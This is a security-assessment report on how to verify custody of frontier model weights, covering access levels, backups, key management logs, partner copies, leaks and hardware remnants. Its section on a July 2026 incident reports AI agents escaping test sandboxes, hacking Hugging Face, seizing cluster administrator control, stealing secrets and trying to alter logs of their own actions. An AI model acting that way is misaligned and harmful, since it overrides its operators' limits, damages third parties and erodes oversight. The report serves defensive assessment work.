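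| Performance counter | Counts of hardware events, such as memory reads | Patterns in the counts can leak secrets |
| Memory dump | A file of everything in memory | The file may contain the weights |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a TEE disables breakpoints, traces and counters. They also warn that memory dumps and performance counters on an accelerator could bypass the protection, so accelerators with built-in TEEs turn off debugging and measurement during the computation.

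An engineer can often reproduce a fault in a model that has the same architecture but random weights, so that a memory dump reveals nothing valuable. This fails if the fault depends on the real weights, for example because the numbers in one layer grow too large for their format. The engineer then has to load the real model outside a TEE or in a TEE's debug mode, which offers little more protection. An assessor can ask how often the KMS released a key for debugging in the past year, who approved each release, and what happened to the resulting files.

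### Files, interfaces and ordinary APIs

A company may say that 200 people "have access" to a model, but only some kinds of access let a person copy its weights. A language model's ordinary application programming interface (API) lets other programs send it prompts and receive answers. A hardened interface offers more, such as activations, but only through a fixed list of operations with limits on the output.

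| Access | What a person can do | Does it create a new copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Read the weights and load them on another machine | Yes, at least in that machine's memory |
| Hardened interface | Request permitted results from a program that runs next to the weights | Only if the program saves a new version or returns enough data to rebuild the weights |
| Ordinary API | Send prompts and read answers | No, unless the API offers fine-tuning |

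Someone who can log in to a research server with the model already loaded, and run their own code there, can write the weights to disk with a single command. The EU Code calls this "non-hardened interface-access". An assessor should count it together with access to files, although the company may call it interface access because nobody downloads a file.

With a fine-tuning API, the customer never receives the weights, but for each customer the developer stores either a small correction to the weights or a full merged copy. The developer could record both under the same label.

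Most work needs less access than researchers find convenient:

| Work | Least access that usually suffices |
|---|---|
| Testing what the model will do | Ordinary API, if necessary to a version without safeguards |
| Reading activations with an established method | Hardened interface |
| Fine-tuning on new data | Hardened interface that accepts the data and keeps the new version on the developer's servers |
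| Developing a new interpretability method | The researcher's own code, run next to the weights after a review |
| Debugging a fault that depends on the weights | Files or full access to memory |

The assessor can compare this list with the permissions people actually have. If a team that only runs question-and-answer tests can read the weight files, the developer could remove that permission without stopping any work.

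### What people leave behind

Even a well-run project leaves data that nobody meant to keep. Five kinds are typical:

- A notebook is an interactive document that mixes code with its results. The program behind it keeps the model in memory until someone closes the session, which may be weeks after the experiment.
- A crash dump is a memory dump that the operating system writes automatically when a program fails. If a 70-gigabyte model was loaded, the file may contain all of it under a name that mentions neither the model nor the project.
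- A cache is a local store of data that a program expects to need again. Software that fetches a model from central storage may keep a copy in the user's folder, where deleting the original has no effect on it.
- Engineers make temporary exports when they convert weights to another file format or compress them for a test.
- Fine-tuned versions outlive their purpose when a project ends or its owner leaves the company.

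A search by file name would miss most of these copies. The assessor can start from the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. If 1,200 jobs loaded the model last quarter and automatic cleanup ran after 1,150 of them, somebody should examine the machines that ran the other 50. The developer can also prevent many leftover copies by giving experiments storage that is erased automatically and by turning off crash dumps on machines that hold weights, although engineers would take longer to fix crashes without the dumps.

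### The July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI shows how much can go wrong in an evaluation environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, without its usual safeguards. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. The models' commands ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no direct internet connection but could fetch software through a shared internal service.

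According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents (models working on their own with software tools) exploited flaws in that service and reached the internet on July 8. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose models were responsible for the intrusion. It reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. The lack of evidence that public models were altered does not show whether the agents read any private ones. Hugging Face was still determining whether the agents had reached customer or partner data.

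OpenAI's own systems were also affected. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, and the log in OpenAI's technical report allows a rough timeline:

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test |

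The secrets included keys to the software service and credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. In a separate test that day, another internal model found signing-key material that agents from an earlier experiment had left in a part of a cache that could be read without a login. The model used the material to create a new administrator credential.

Whether the agents reached any weights is unknown. OpenAI's technical report does not address the question or state whether any of the 956 secrets could give access to stored weights. OpenAI's assurance that customer data were unaffected does not answer the question either. There is some reason to doubt that the agents reached weights. Sandboxes run a model's commands, so the model itself can run elsewhere, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the compromised cluster as one that supported virtual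 machines. The agents were also looking for test answers rather than weights. But they obtained credentials for several other systems, and those credentials may have worked well beyond the cluster.

OpenAI's response shows more about its inventory. The company reported that by July 23 it had stopped all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. On July 29, it shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI also removed available copies from their "original research locations", moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. In a July 28 update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) had already described the research model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers.

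The late discovery suggests that OpenAI could not immediately produce a complete list of running versions, even in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the registry was incomplete, because the registry could have listed the checkpoint without linking it to the right family. An assessor could test this in a drill by naming a model family and timing how long the company takes to find every version.

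The stolen secrets also show why a KMS should require an attestation as well as a valid credential. Otherwise, an intruder who has read the credential could use it to decrypt the weights. Credentials for monitoring systems need separate attention because an intruder who can interfere with the sensors may make the logs an assessor relies on less reliable. OpenAI found that the agents' attempts to alter records of their own actions did not affect the logs its monitors saw, but that finding concerns the agents' transcripts, not records of access to weights.

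Outside investigators examined part of the incident. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The period they reviewed ended six days before the agents read the secrets. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check key findings from the wider investigation, but it was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

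Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The assessor should ask any developer that runs such tests for a list of the secrets reachable from the test environment and what each one opens. The request to OpenAI should also cover the weight storage and KMS logs from July 19 until staff had replaced every exposed credential.

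### What the EU Code asks for on both sides

The EU Code asks developers to give evaluators deep access to a model and also to keep people and software away from its weights. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams receive adequate access, including, as appropriate:

- activations
- gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the result
- logits, the raw scores from which the model picks its next token
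- chains of thought, the model's written reasoning
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model

Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators. A developer doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Under Appendix 4.3, by contrast, developers authorize only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, and they check that list at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools review every interface for flaws and leaks. Developers also limit how many people have non-hardened access, and Appendix 4.4 adds background checks.

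The argument for deep access is that a weaker test can give false reassurance. If evaluators see only the finished product, they measure the model and its safeguards together, but a thief may be able to remove the safeguards. Access to activations may also help evaluators detect sandbagging, the Code's term for a model deliberately performing badly on a test. Developers also have an interest in favorable results, so outsiders need enough access to challenge those results.

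Security staff can reply that each additional person and program is another route to the weights. A helpful-only model is a particularly attractive target, and an outside evaluator may have weaker defenses than the developer. The July incident partly supports this argument, since it began in an environment where OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. But it also shows the value of letting outsiders read raw evidence. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning.

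The two appendices conflict less than they seem to. Everything in Appendix 3.4 is either the output of a computation or a version of the model that the developer can run itself, so evaluators rarely need the weight files. The appendix also tells developers to consider the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions. For established methods, a hardened interface can satisfy both appendices. New research is harder because nobody knows in advance which operations the interface should offer.

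As a compromise, evaluators can work on the developer's systems, at its offices or through a restricted remote connection. The weights then stay where the developer already guards them, and the evaluator has no copy to store or delete. But the developer controls the machines and could watch the tests. Appendix 3.5 therefore forbids developers to store or analyze the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluators' permission. That rule protects the evaluators' independence but makes it harder to notice someone collecting activations to rebuild a layer. Limiting how much data the system returns would help, because the system can count bytes without anyone reading the content.

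Evaluators can also send their code to the weights. The developer or a trusted third party reviews the program, runs it next to the model and returns only the agreed results. This lets evaluators use new methods, but the reviews take time. An evaluator who runs 200 experiments in 20 business days needs ten reviews a day. At two hours each, those reviews would occupy two and a half full-time reviewers. With a catalog of approved operations, people would need to read only unfamiliar code. The reviewer must also check whether the code could hide weights in permitted results, such as a long table of "test scores" whose digits encode part of the model.

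What happens when an evaluation ends matters more to an assessor than the arrangement on paper. Suppose a developer creates an evaluator's account the day after a six-monthly check, and the work takes four weeks. Without an expiry date, the account could stay open for another five months even if the developer followed the Code's minimum schedule. The assessor should look for automatic expiry and confirm that the developer has deleted versions made only for the test or entered them in the registry.

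### How many people can reach the weights

In their public commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI describe approval by more than one person but do not say how many people have access to weights. OpenAI came closer to giving a number in its account of the July incident, where it said that only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used the research model. That excludes anyone who could have read the model's files but did not use it. In August, OpenAI announced further controls on access to weights but gave no figures.

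Requiring approval also doesn't limit how long access lasts. If two managers approve every request but permissions never expire, 200 approvals over two years can leave 200 people with access, whereas if each approval covers one file for one day, perhaps three people have access at any moment. The assessor needs the current list of people with access, the date and reason for each entry, and the lists from the last two checks.

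The number of people who can reach the weights can be much larger than the official number because some people have indirect access. Suppose 40 researchers have permission to read the weight files, 15 administrators can grant themselves that permission, and 300 employees can run their own code through a service account that has it. If the groups don't overlap, 355 people can reach the weights. AI agents belong in the count too, because an agent running under an employee's account or a service account can use that account's permissions.

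## Checking backups, copies held by partners and the keys that open them

People who run a company's backups, and people at partner companies that hold copies, can also reach a model's weights. In late 2023, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half of his time on protecting "that one file", meaning the weights of Claude. But every company needs more than one copy of such a file, and each extra copy requires storage, administrators and a key.

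### Why one file becomes many

A developer that lost its weights to a disk failure, an accidental deletion or ransomware would have to repeat the training run. To avoid that, it might keep the main file in one data center, a replica in another region, a backup with a second cloud provider and an offline copy on tape. Several teams of administrators would probably manage these four copies.

Backup rules usually apply to a whole storage system. Suppose a company backs up its research storage to two sites every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. An engineer creates a helpful-only version of a model on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday. The engineer can truthfully report that the file is gone, but two copies remain in the backups for another three months. The assessor should count a deleted version as existing until the last backup that contains it has expired. Companies also test their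 backups by restoring files to a spare machine, and each test creates another copy, often in plaintext.

Whether a backup is encrypted depends on how the developer protects the original. With ordinary disk encryption, the operating system decrypts a file whenever a permitted program reads it. The backup program therefore receives plaintext, and only the backup system's own settings protect the new copy. If the developer encrypted the weight file itself before storing it, the backup program copies ciphertext, which only the original's key can decrypt. In both cases the developer can truthfully say that it encrypts its storage, so the assessor has to ask which key opens the backup.

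### Envelope encryption, step by step

A KMS doesn't encrypt the weights directly. Amazon's accepts at most 4,096 bytes of plaintext per request, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a security firm's guide to using Amazon's TEEs with its KMS. Developers therefore use envelope encryption, with a data key *K* for the weights and a root key *R*, kept in the KMS, for *K*. AWS's *Generate data keys* describes the procedure:

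1. The program that prepares the weights asks the KMS for a data key. The KMS returns *K* in plaintext, along with a version of *K* encrypted with *R*.
2. The program encrypts the weights with *K* and then erases the plaintext *K* from its memory.
3. It stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted *K* together.
4. To open the file later, a program sends the encrypted *K* to the KMS. If the access rules allow it, the KMS decrypts *K* and returns it.

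The stored package therefore has two parts:

package = Encrypt(*K*; weights) + Encrypt(*R*; *K*)

Every backup of the package contains both parts, and the same *K* opens all of them. *K* is typically 32 bytes long, short enough to write down by hand. AWS states that its KMS does not store, manage or track data keys after issuing them, so the KMS does not enforce step 2. If the preparation program runs outside a TEE, an engineer who writes down *K* at that point can open any backup of the file years later without contacting the KMS again.

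Changing the root key doesn't protect existing packages. After a rotation, the KMS uses a new version of *R* for new data, but AWS keeps the old versions so that customers can still read what they encrypted earlier. Trail of Bits warns that data keys under a compromised root key therefore remain readable. To shut out someone who has *K*, the developer must encrypt the weights again with a new data key and destroy every old package, including those in backups. It can't do this to packages that have already been stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe thieves who steal encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail, so a stolen encrypted backup still counts against a custody claim. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI began replacing the encryption keys of the affected checkpoints. An assessor would want to know whether it also replaced the data keys and what it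 did about older backups.

Keys need backups too, because losing *R* makes every package under it unreadable (some developers deliberately delete data this way). Trail of Bits recommends a waiting period before the KMS deletes a key, and keys that work in several regions if the system has to survive a regional outage. On AWS, each region's copy of such a key has its own access rules, so an assessor who reads the rules in only one region could miss a permission in another.

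### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the KMS. The last column of the table matters more to an assessor judging the developer than to a developer worried about theft.

| Location | Who could get around the rules | Main difficulty | Who keeps the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's service | The provider, or a thief with the developer's administrator account | Little extra engineering, but the developer must trust the provider | The provider |
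| The developer's own machine | Whoever controls that machine | The developer must protect the keys, check attestations correctly and secure a connection over an outside network | The developer |
| Inside the TEE | Whoever can change the approved code | Some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key | The program in the TEE |

A cloud key management service is the most convenient option and the only one where a company other than the developer records each request. If the key management service runs on the developer's own machine, the developer could edit the log before handing it over. The assessor can reduce this risk by having new entries sent immediately to storage the developer cannot change.

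A KMS inside the TEE protects the weights best, because the key never leaves the hardware. But some TEEs lose everything in memory when they restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping a TEE running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory. That would be a poor way to protect a long-term backup, since one power failure could make the backup permanently unreadable. A developer who relies on this design probably has another copy of the weights under a different key, and the assessor should ask where it is.

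### How a thief can decrypt the weights while every server passes attestation

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the root key that protects them, and edits the key's access rules to allow decryption from outside the TEE. With invented times, the night might look like this:

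| Time | Event | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | A serving TEE loads the model | Decryption, with the TEE's identifier and the hash of its code |
| 02:10 | The stolen account gives itself access to the key | Change of rules |
| 02:12 | The account decrypts the data key | Decryption, without an identifier or hash |
| 02:15 | The account restores the old rules | Change of rules |
| 09:00 | Every server sends the assessor a valid attestation | None |

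The access rules are also correct again at 09:00, so an assessor who checks the servers and the current rules will find nothing wrong. The assessor needs the full history of the rules, because only the entries from 02:10 to 02:15 show the theft.

Sometimes an insider can use a key without editing its policy. Trail of Bits prints a policy whose entry for the account's root user opens the key to any role in the account whose own permissions include it, though the policy seems to allow only the root user and one approved TEE. The assessor therefore has to read the roles' permissions as well as the key's policy.

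A developer can add a rule that prevents anyone, including the developer, from changing the policy. According to Trail of Bits, this makes updates and bug fixes difficult, and the owner of a key can still ask AWS support to restore the default policy. The firm knows of no public, append-only log where outsiders could see such changes. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights, which leaves an attacker much less time to use a stolen account.

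### What the key log records

Each entry in Amazon's log names the account that made the request, the time, the network address and the root key. AWS's *Logging API calls for the Nitro Enclaves with Amazon CloudTrail* shows two more fields for requests from Amazon's TEEs: the TEE's identifier and the hash of its program. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* says these fields appear only if the request included a signed attestation. An assessor can therefore filter a year of entries for decryptions that lack these fields and ask the developer to explain each one.

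Much of what can happen to the weights leaves no entry:

| Event | Trace in the KMS log |
|---|---|
| A TEE requests the data key | Entry with identifier and code hash |
| An employee's account requests the data key | Entry without those fields |
| An engineer uses a data key noted down earlier | None |
| A program copies the weights after decrypting them | None |
| Someone copies the plaintext before encryption | None |
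| Someone copies the encrypted package | None, though the storage system may log it |

The log entry for the request that created the data key deserves particular attention. If it has no attestation fields and the KMS returned *K* in plaintext, then *K* was readable outside a TEE from the start, and whoever ran the program could have kept it. Later decryption entries can't rule that out, even if they are all flawless.

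The log may also not show which model a program opened. AWS's sample entries identify the root key but not the file, so if one root key protects 40 models, a decryption could concern any of them. Developers can add a label, called an encryption context, to each request, and the log will include it. Using a separate root key for each model would also make the log clearer, and would limit the damage if one key were compromised. AWS shows only recent events unless the customer sets up a continuous record. The assessor should compare the date that record began with the date the model was first encrypted. If the key was released before the record began, that release may have left no surviving entry.

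### Copies that partners hold

A developer may count dozens of companies as partners, but only some of them hold weights.

| Partner | Holds the weights? | Who normally controls the key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that rents out machines | Yes, in the developer's account | The developer, often through the provider's KMS |
| Cloud provider that sells the model through its own service | Yes, in the provider's account | Depends on the contract |
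| Reseller that forwards requests to the developer | No | Not applicable |
| Customer that runs the model on its own machines | Yes | The customer, unless a key-release service prevents it |

Amazon Bedrock belongs in the second row. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider cannot access. This keeps customers' prompts from the model's developer, but it also prevents the developer from inspecting the account that holds its weights, so the developer must rely on Amazon's reports to inventory these copies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for data security, but the description appears in rules about prompts and responses, so an assessor should ask separately whether Amazon's staff can reach the weights.

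Customers of a service such as Amazon Bedrock can create further copies. A customized model normally exists only in the region and account where the customer made it, but AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) explains how to copy some types elsewhere. Customers can encrypt a customized model with a key they manage. According to AWS, Bedrock then receives permission to use that key, so the encryption doesn't keep the model from Amazon.

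Public statements about who holds weights go out of date. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute its proprietary and unreleased weights outside the company and its partner Microsoft. Terms that OpenAI published in October 2025 extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and listed weights among the intellectual property Microsoft keeps rights to. These legal rights don't show which files Microsoft has. AWS's rules for Bedrock now cover closed OpenAI models as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so an assessor who relied on the 2023 statement would probably overlook Amazon.

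### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

The two best-known leaks of language models began with copies that the developer had handed over. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a model with up to 65 billion parameters, for download by approved researchers. On March 3, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. In a letter that the US Senate (2023) published in June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted sandbox instead.

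In January 2024, a Hugging Face user posted a model called miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and another user soon produced an uncompressed one. Mensch also said the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the model. A developer that marks each recipient's copy differently can trace a leaked file to its recipient, but only after the leak.

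News reports can blur the difference between using a model and holding a copy of it. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private chat had used Anthropic's Mythos without authorization, partly through a member who worked for one of the company's contractors. The group reportedly used what it knew of Anthropic's past practice to guess where to find the model. Access control failed, but nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so the incident doesn't refute a claim that every copy is under control.

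Newer tools try to let customers run a model without getting a usable file. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 as an open standard for weights on customers' machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a key broker that releases the decryption key only after the customer's server passes attestation. The developer can later withdraw access, but this doesn't recover unencrypted weights that a customer has already extracted.

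OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs in one ordinary program with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite can pass without any protected hardware. A developer who cites the standard should therefore show results from the customer's machines.

### Models that a developer intends to keep

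Retirement doesn't necessarily reduce the number of copies to zero. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

- In tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement.
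- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- More speculatively, models might have interests of their own that matter morally.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the promise a step beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

The promise means that Anthropic has to protect these weights indefinitely. It can't delete them to end its security duty under the EU Code, although that duty may lapse once public models are equally capable. Because the company must also preserve the keys, an encrypted copy stolen today may remain decryptable for decades. But Anthropic could keep the promise with one encrypted package and a backup of each model, and delete everything else, including checkpoints and exploratory versions that were never used significantly. A preserved original would also help investigators, who could compare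 it with a leaked file that someone had altered.

The theft of an old model usually matters less as newer public models overtake it. Public models may take much longer to overtake one with rare and dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in widely used software. An assessor should therefore base the level of protection an archive needs on what the model can do, regardless of its age or whether the company still sells it.

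A retired model may still be running. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still reach it through the company's website and others can request API access. Its weights are therefore loaded on servers as well as stored in an archive. If an inventory lists a model only as "retired", the assessor should ask which servers can still load it and when the KMS last released its key.

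## Checking for remnants in GPU memory, storage and retired hardware

When a developer deletes a copy of the weights or shuts down a server, the copy disappears from the inventory, but some of its data may remain in GPU memory, on the drives that stored the weights, or in equipment that has left the data center. For each of these places, the assessor needs to know how much of the model it could still hold, who could read it, and what would show that the data is gone.

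### GPU memory

A GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory can hold about 14% of a 2-terabyte model, and a rack of 72 such GPUs can hold ten copies. When a program ends, the driver (the software that operates the GPU) marks the program's memory as free, but the data stays there until something overwrites it. Nvidia's standard function for allocating GPU memory is not guaranteed to clear it first, so the driver and its settings determine whether the next program can read what the last one left.

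Remnants in GPU memory are large but usually short-lived. They last until another program reuses the memory, the system overwrites it with zeros, or the power goes off. Without power, memory chips lose their contents within seconds or minutes, or more slowly if someone cools them. To read the remnants in time, a thief would normally have to run a program on the same GPU soon after the model stopped. Any colleague whose job runs next on a research cluster could try this, as could the next customer on a rented machine.

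An operator can scrub GPU memory after every job or reset the GPU between users. Not every kind of reset clears the memory, so the assessor should check the manufacturer's documentation for the exact GPU model. Confidential-computing mode protects the memory while the AI model runs, so the main risk is that, after the session ends, the GPU serves another user without first clearing it. Protected environments can also leave data behind. AMD (2025) disclosed a flaw in its security processor, which it rated low severity, that could expose leftover data from a TEE driver.

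The assessor can test directly whether GPU memory is cleared between jobs. One account fills a GPU's memory with a known pattern and ends its job. A second account then starts a job on the same GPU and looks for the pattern. A clean result applies only to the driver version and settings tested, so the developer should repeat the test after updates.

### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the best-known GPU leak of this kind, which involved a much smaller memory. The flaw was in the handling of local memory, a fast working area next to each group of processing units. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card, has 84 such areas of 64 kilobytes each, or about 5.5 megabytes in total.

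The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers with two small programs. The first filled local memory with a known number, and the second read local memory without writing to it. If the number appeared, the GPU had not cleared the memory in between. The second program can be shorter than ten lines, needs no special privileges and leaves no log entry.

They then attacked a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on the AMD card. Each call to the GPU leaked about 5.5 megabytes, and the model had roughly 33 layers:

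33 × 5.5 megabytes ≈ 181 megabytes per query

About 80 megabytes of this was fragments of weights, enough for the attacker to recognize which public model the victim was using and download it. The input to the model's last layer took up only 4 kilobytes and fit entirely into local memory, so the attacker could steal it, multiply it by the downloaded weights and reconstruct the chatbot's response.

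The attack recovered the chatbot's responses, but the attacker got the complete weights from a public download. The paper version of *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) states that the victim must be using an open model that the attacker can obtain. The 80 megabytes leaked were less than 2% of even this small model, and further queries might have leaked many of the same fragments. The researchers had also replaced one of the chatbot's calculation routines with their own for the demonstration.

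| Manufacturer | Finding in January 2024 | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | Still investigating fixes |
| Apple | Some devices affected | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips |
| Qualcomm | Some devices affected | Firmware update for some of them |
| Imagination | Google found affected devices | Fix in a December 2023 software release |
| Nvidia | Not affected, according to the company | None needed |
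| Arm | Not affected, according to the company | None needed |
| Intel | No leak in the researchers' tests | No reply |

AMD later created an operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses* reports that AMD planned from the start to leave this mode off until an administrator enabled it. SentinelOne's database entry on the flaw, *CVE-2023-4969*, lists AMD's Instinct data center accelerators from the MI100 to the MI300X among the affected products.

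A separate AMD bulletin, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, covers data left in registers, the small stores that hold the values a GPU is currently using. AMD began releasing fixes in May 2024, but the firmware update that separates virtual machines on the MI210 accelerator came in June 2025. The protective mode is again off by default, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs would otherwise share. An assessor should ask for the setting on shared machines, because the protection can be off even when the driver is up to date.

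Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were less likely to be exposed because they rarely let customers share a GPU, but it had no conclusive evidence. It did observe the leak on Linux servers with several users and between containers, and a shared research cluster may be set up similarly.

### Why overwriting fails on flash drives

Drives keep remnants for much longer than GPUs. On a traditional hard disk, overwriting a file normally replaces the old data in the same physical place. Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data in flash memory, which works differently:

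1. Flash consists of pages, grouped into blocks. The drive can write to an empty page, but it has to erase a whole block, typically 64 to 256 pages, before it can reuse any of them.
2. When the computer overwrites a file, the drive writes the new data to empty pages elsewhere and updates its internal map.
3. The old pages keep the old data until the drive erases their block, which may take a long time on a drive that is rarely in use.

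SSDs also contain more flash than their listed capacity, partly to replace worn-out blocks. Old data can remain in this spare area, where the computer cannot address it.

In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured what data survived erasure. They filled drives with 88-byte "fingerprints" that identified each round of writing, applied an erasure method, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200.

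| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Of 12 drives, eight offered it. Four erased reliably, three failed at least under some conditions, and one encrypted its data, so the team could not verify the result |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1% of its data after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file | Between 4% and 75% of the contents remained on internal SSDs |
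| Overwriting free space 100 times | Between 79% and 87% of the deleted data remained on the SSD tested |
| Degaussing (applying a strong magnetic field) | All data remained on all seven chips tested |

One of the drives that failed reported a successful erasure, although all its data remained and a computer could still open its file system. The drives had between 6% and 25% more flash than their stated capacity. In another test, the team found up to 16 old copies of some of the 1,000 small files it used.

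If a 2-terabyte weight file behaved like the files in the study, overwriting it would leave between 80 gigabytes and 1.5 terabytes, but the study's percentages are too old to apply to a modern data center. None of the 12 drives had the "sanitize" command, which was then still in draft. All the main types of drive interface now offer a command that reaches every relevant physical location, according to *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage* (Hatfield, 2022), a presentation by the chair of the group that wrote the standard. But overwriting one file still goes through the drive's internal map, so an assessor should not accept an overwrite as proof of deletion on an SSD.

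A thief normally needs either the drive itself and some technical skill, or control of the drive's firmware, to read remnants in the spare area. An administrator who can only log in to the server cannot reach those remnants.

### Swap files, snapshots and storage caches

Ordinary tools can read other leftover data. When a server runs short of main memory, its operating system may move some of the contents to a swap file on a drive. Plaintext weights can end up there because checkpoints pass through main memory on their way to storage. The swap file may hold only scattered pieces of the weights, but they can survive a restart.

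A snapshot preserves the state of a storage system at one moment. If an engineer deletes a checkpoint at noon, a snapshot from 11 o'clock still contains the whole checkpoint, and an administrator can restore it with one command. Large storage systems may also keep recently used files in a cache of fast drives, where a deleted file can remain until the system reuses the space.

A developer can turn off swapping on machines that load weights, or encrypt the swap file with a key that the machine creates at startup and never saves. Snapshots need expiry dates. The assessor should ask for a list of the snapshots that include storage holding weights and treat each one as a full copy, since anyone who can restore it gets a usable model.

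### Hardware that leaves the data center

Parts fail constantly in a large cluster, and some go back to the manufacturer. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) treats a drive under repair as still under the owner's control if the repair contract protects the confidentiality of its data, or if the technician works on site under supervision. It treats a drive exchanged under warranty, which the owner will not get back, as outside the owner's control.

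A broken drive may no longer accept an erase command even though someone could still read the data on its chips. The owner may then have to destroy it. A warranty may require the owner to return failed drives instead, so the assessor should check whether the developer has bought the right to keep them.

One drive rarely contains a whole frontier model. If a storage system spreads a checkpoint evenly over 100 drives, each holds 1%, but a recycling company that collects all 100 has the complete file. It may not need every drive, because storage systems often add redundant data to survive the loss of a few. Replacing an entire storage system therefore deserves more attention than losing one drive.

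The main memory of a retired GPU should be empty after a few days without power. Accelerator boards and servers also contain flash chips for firmware, and servers may have local drives that held checkpoints. Manufacturers can supply a statement of volatility, which lists the parts that keep data without power. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise caution when comparing these statements because manufacturers word them differently.

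Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, reports a 2026 survey in which more than 30% of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year. A third of those leaks came from redeployed drives or devices that still held data. The survey comes from Blancco, which sells erasure software, and it doesn't measure how often AI developers leak data this way.

### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST SP 800-88 is the usual US reference for erasing data from equipment. Revision 2, from September 2025, replaced the 2014 version. It keeps three methods, which Chandramouli and Hibbard define in the July draft by the effort needed to recover the data.

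| Method | What it should prevent | Typical technique | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Recovery through the drive's normal interface | Overwriting every address the user can reach | Yes |
| Purge | Recovery with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | A built-in command that erases all blocks, or destruction of the encryption key | Usually |
| Destroy | Laboratory recovery and any further use | Melting or burning | No |

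Clearing an SSD isn't enough for frontier weights, because it can leave data in the drive's spare area. According to Connolly, the final guidelines recommend purging high-sensitivity drives that stay inside the organization and destroying those that leave it.

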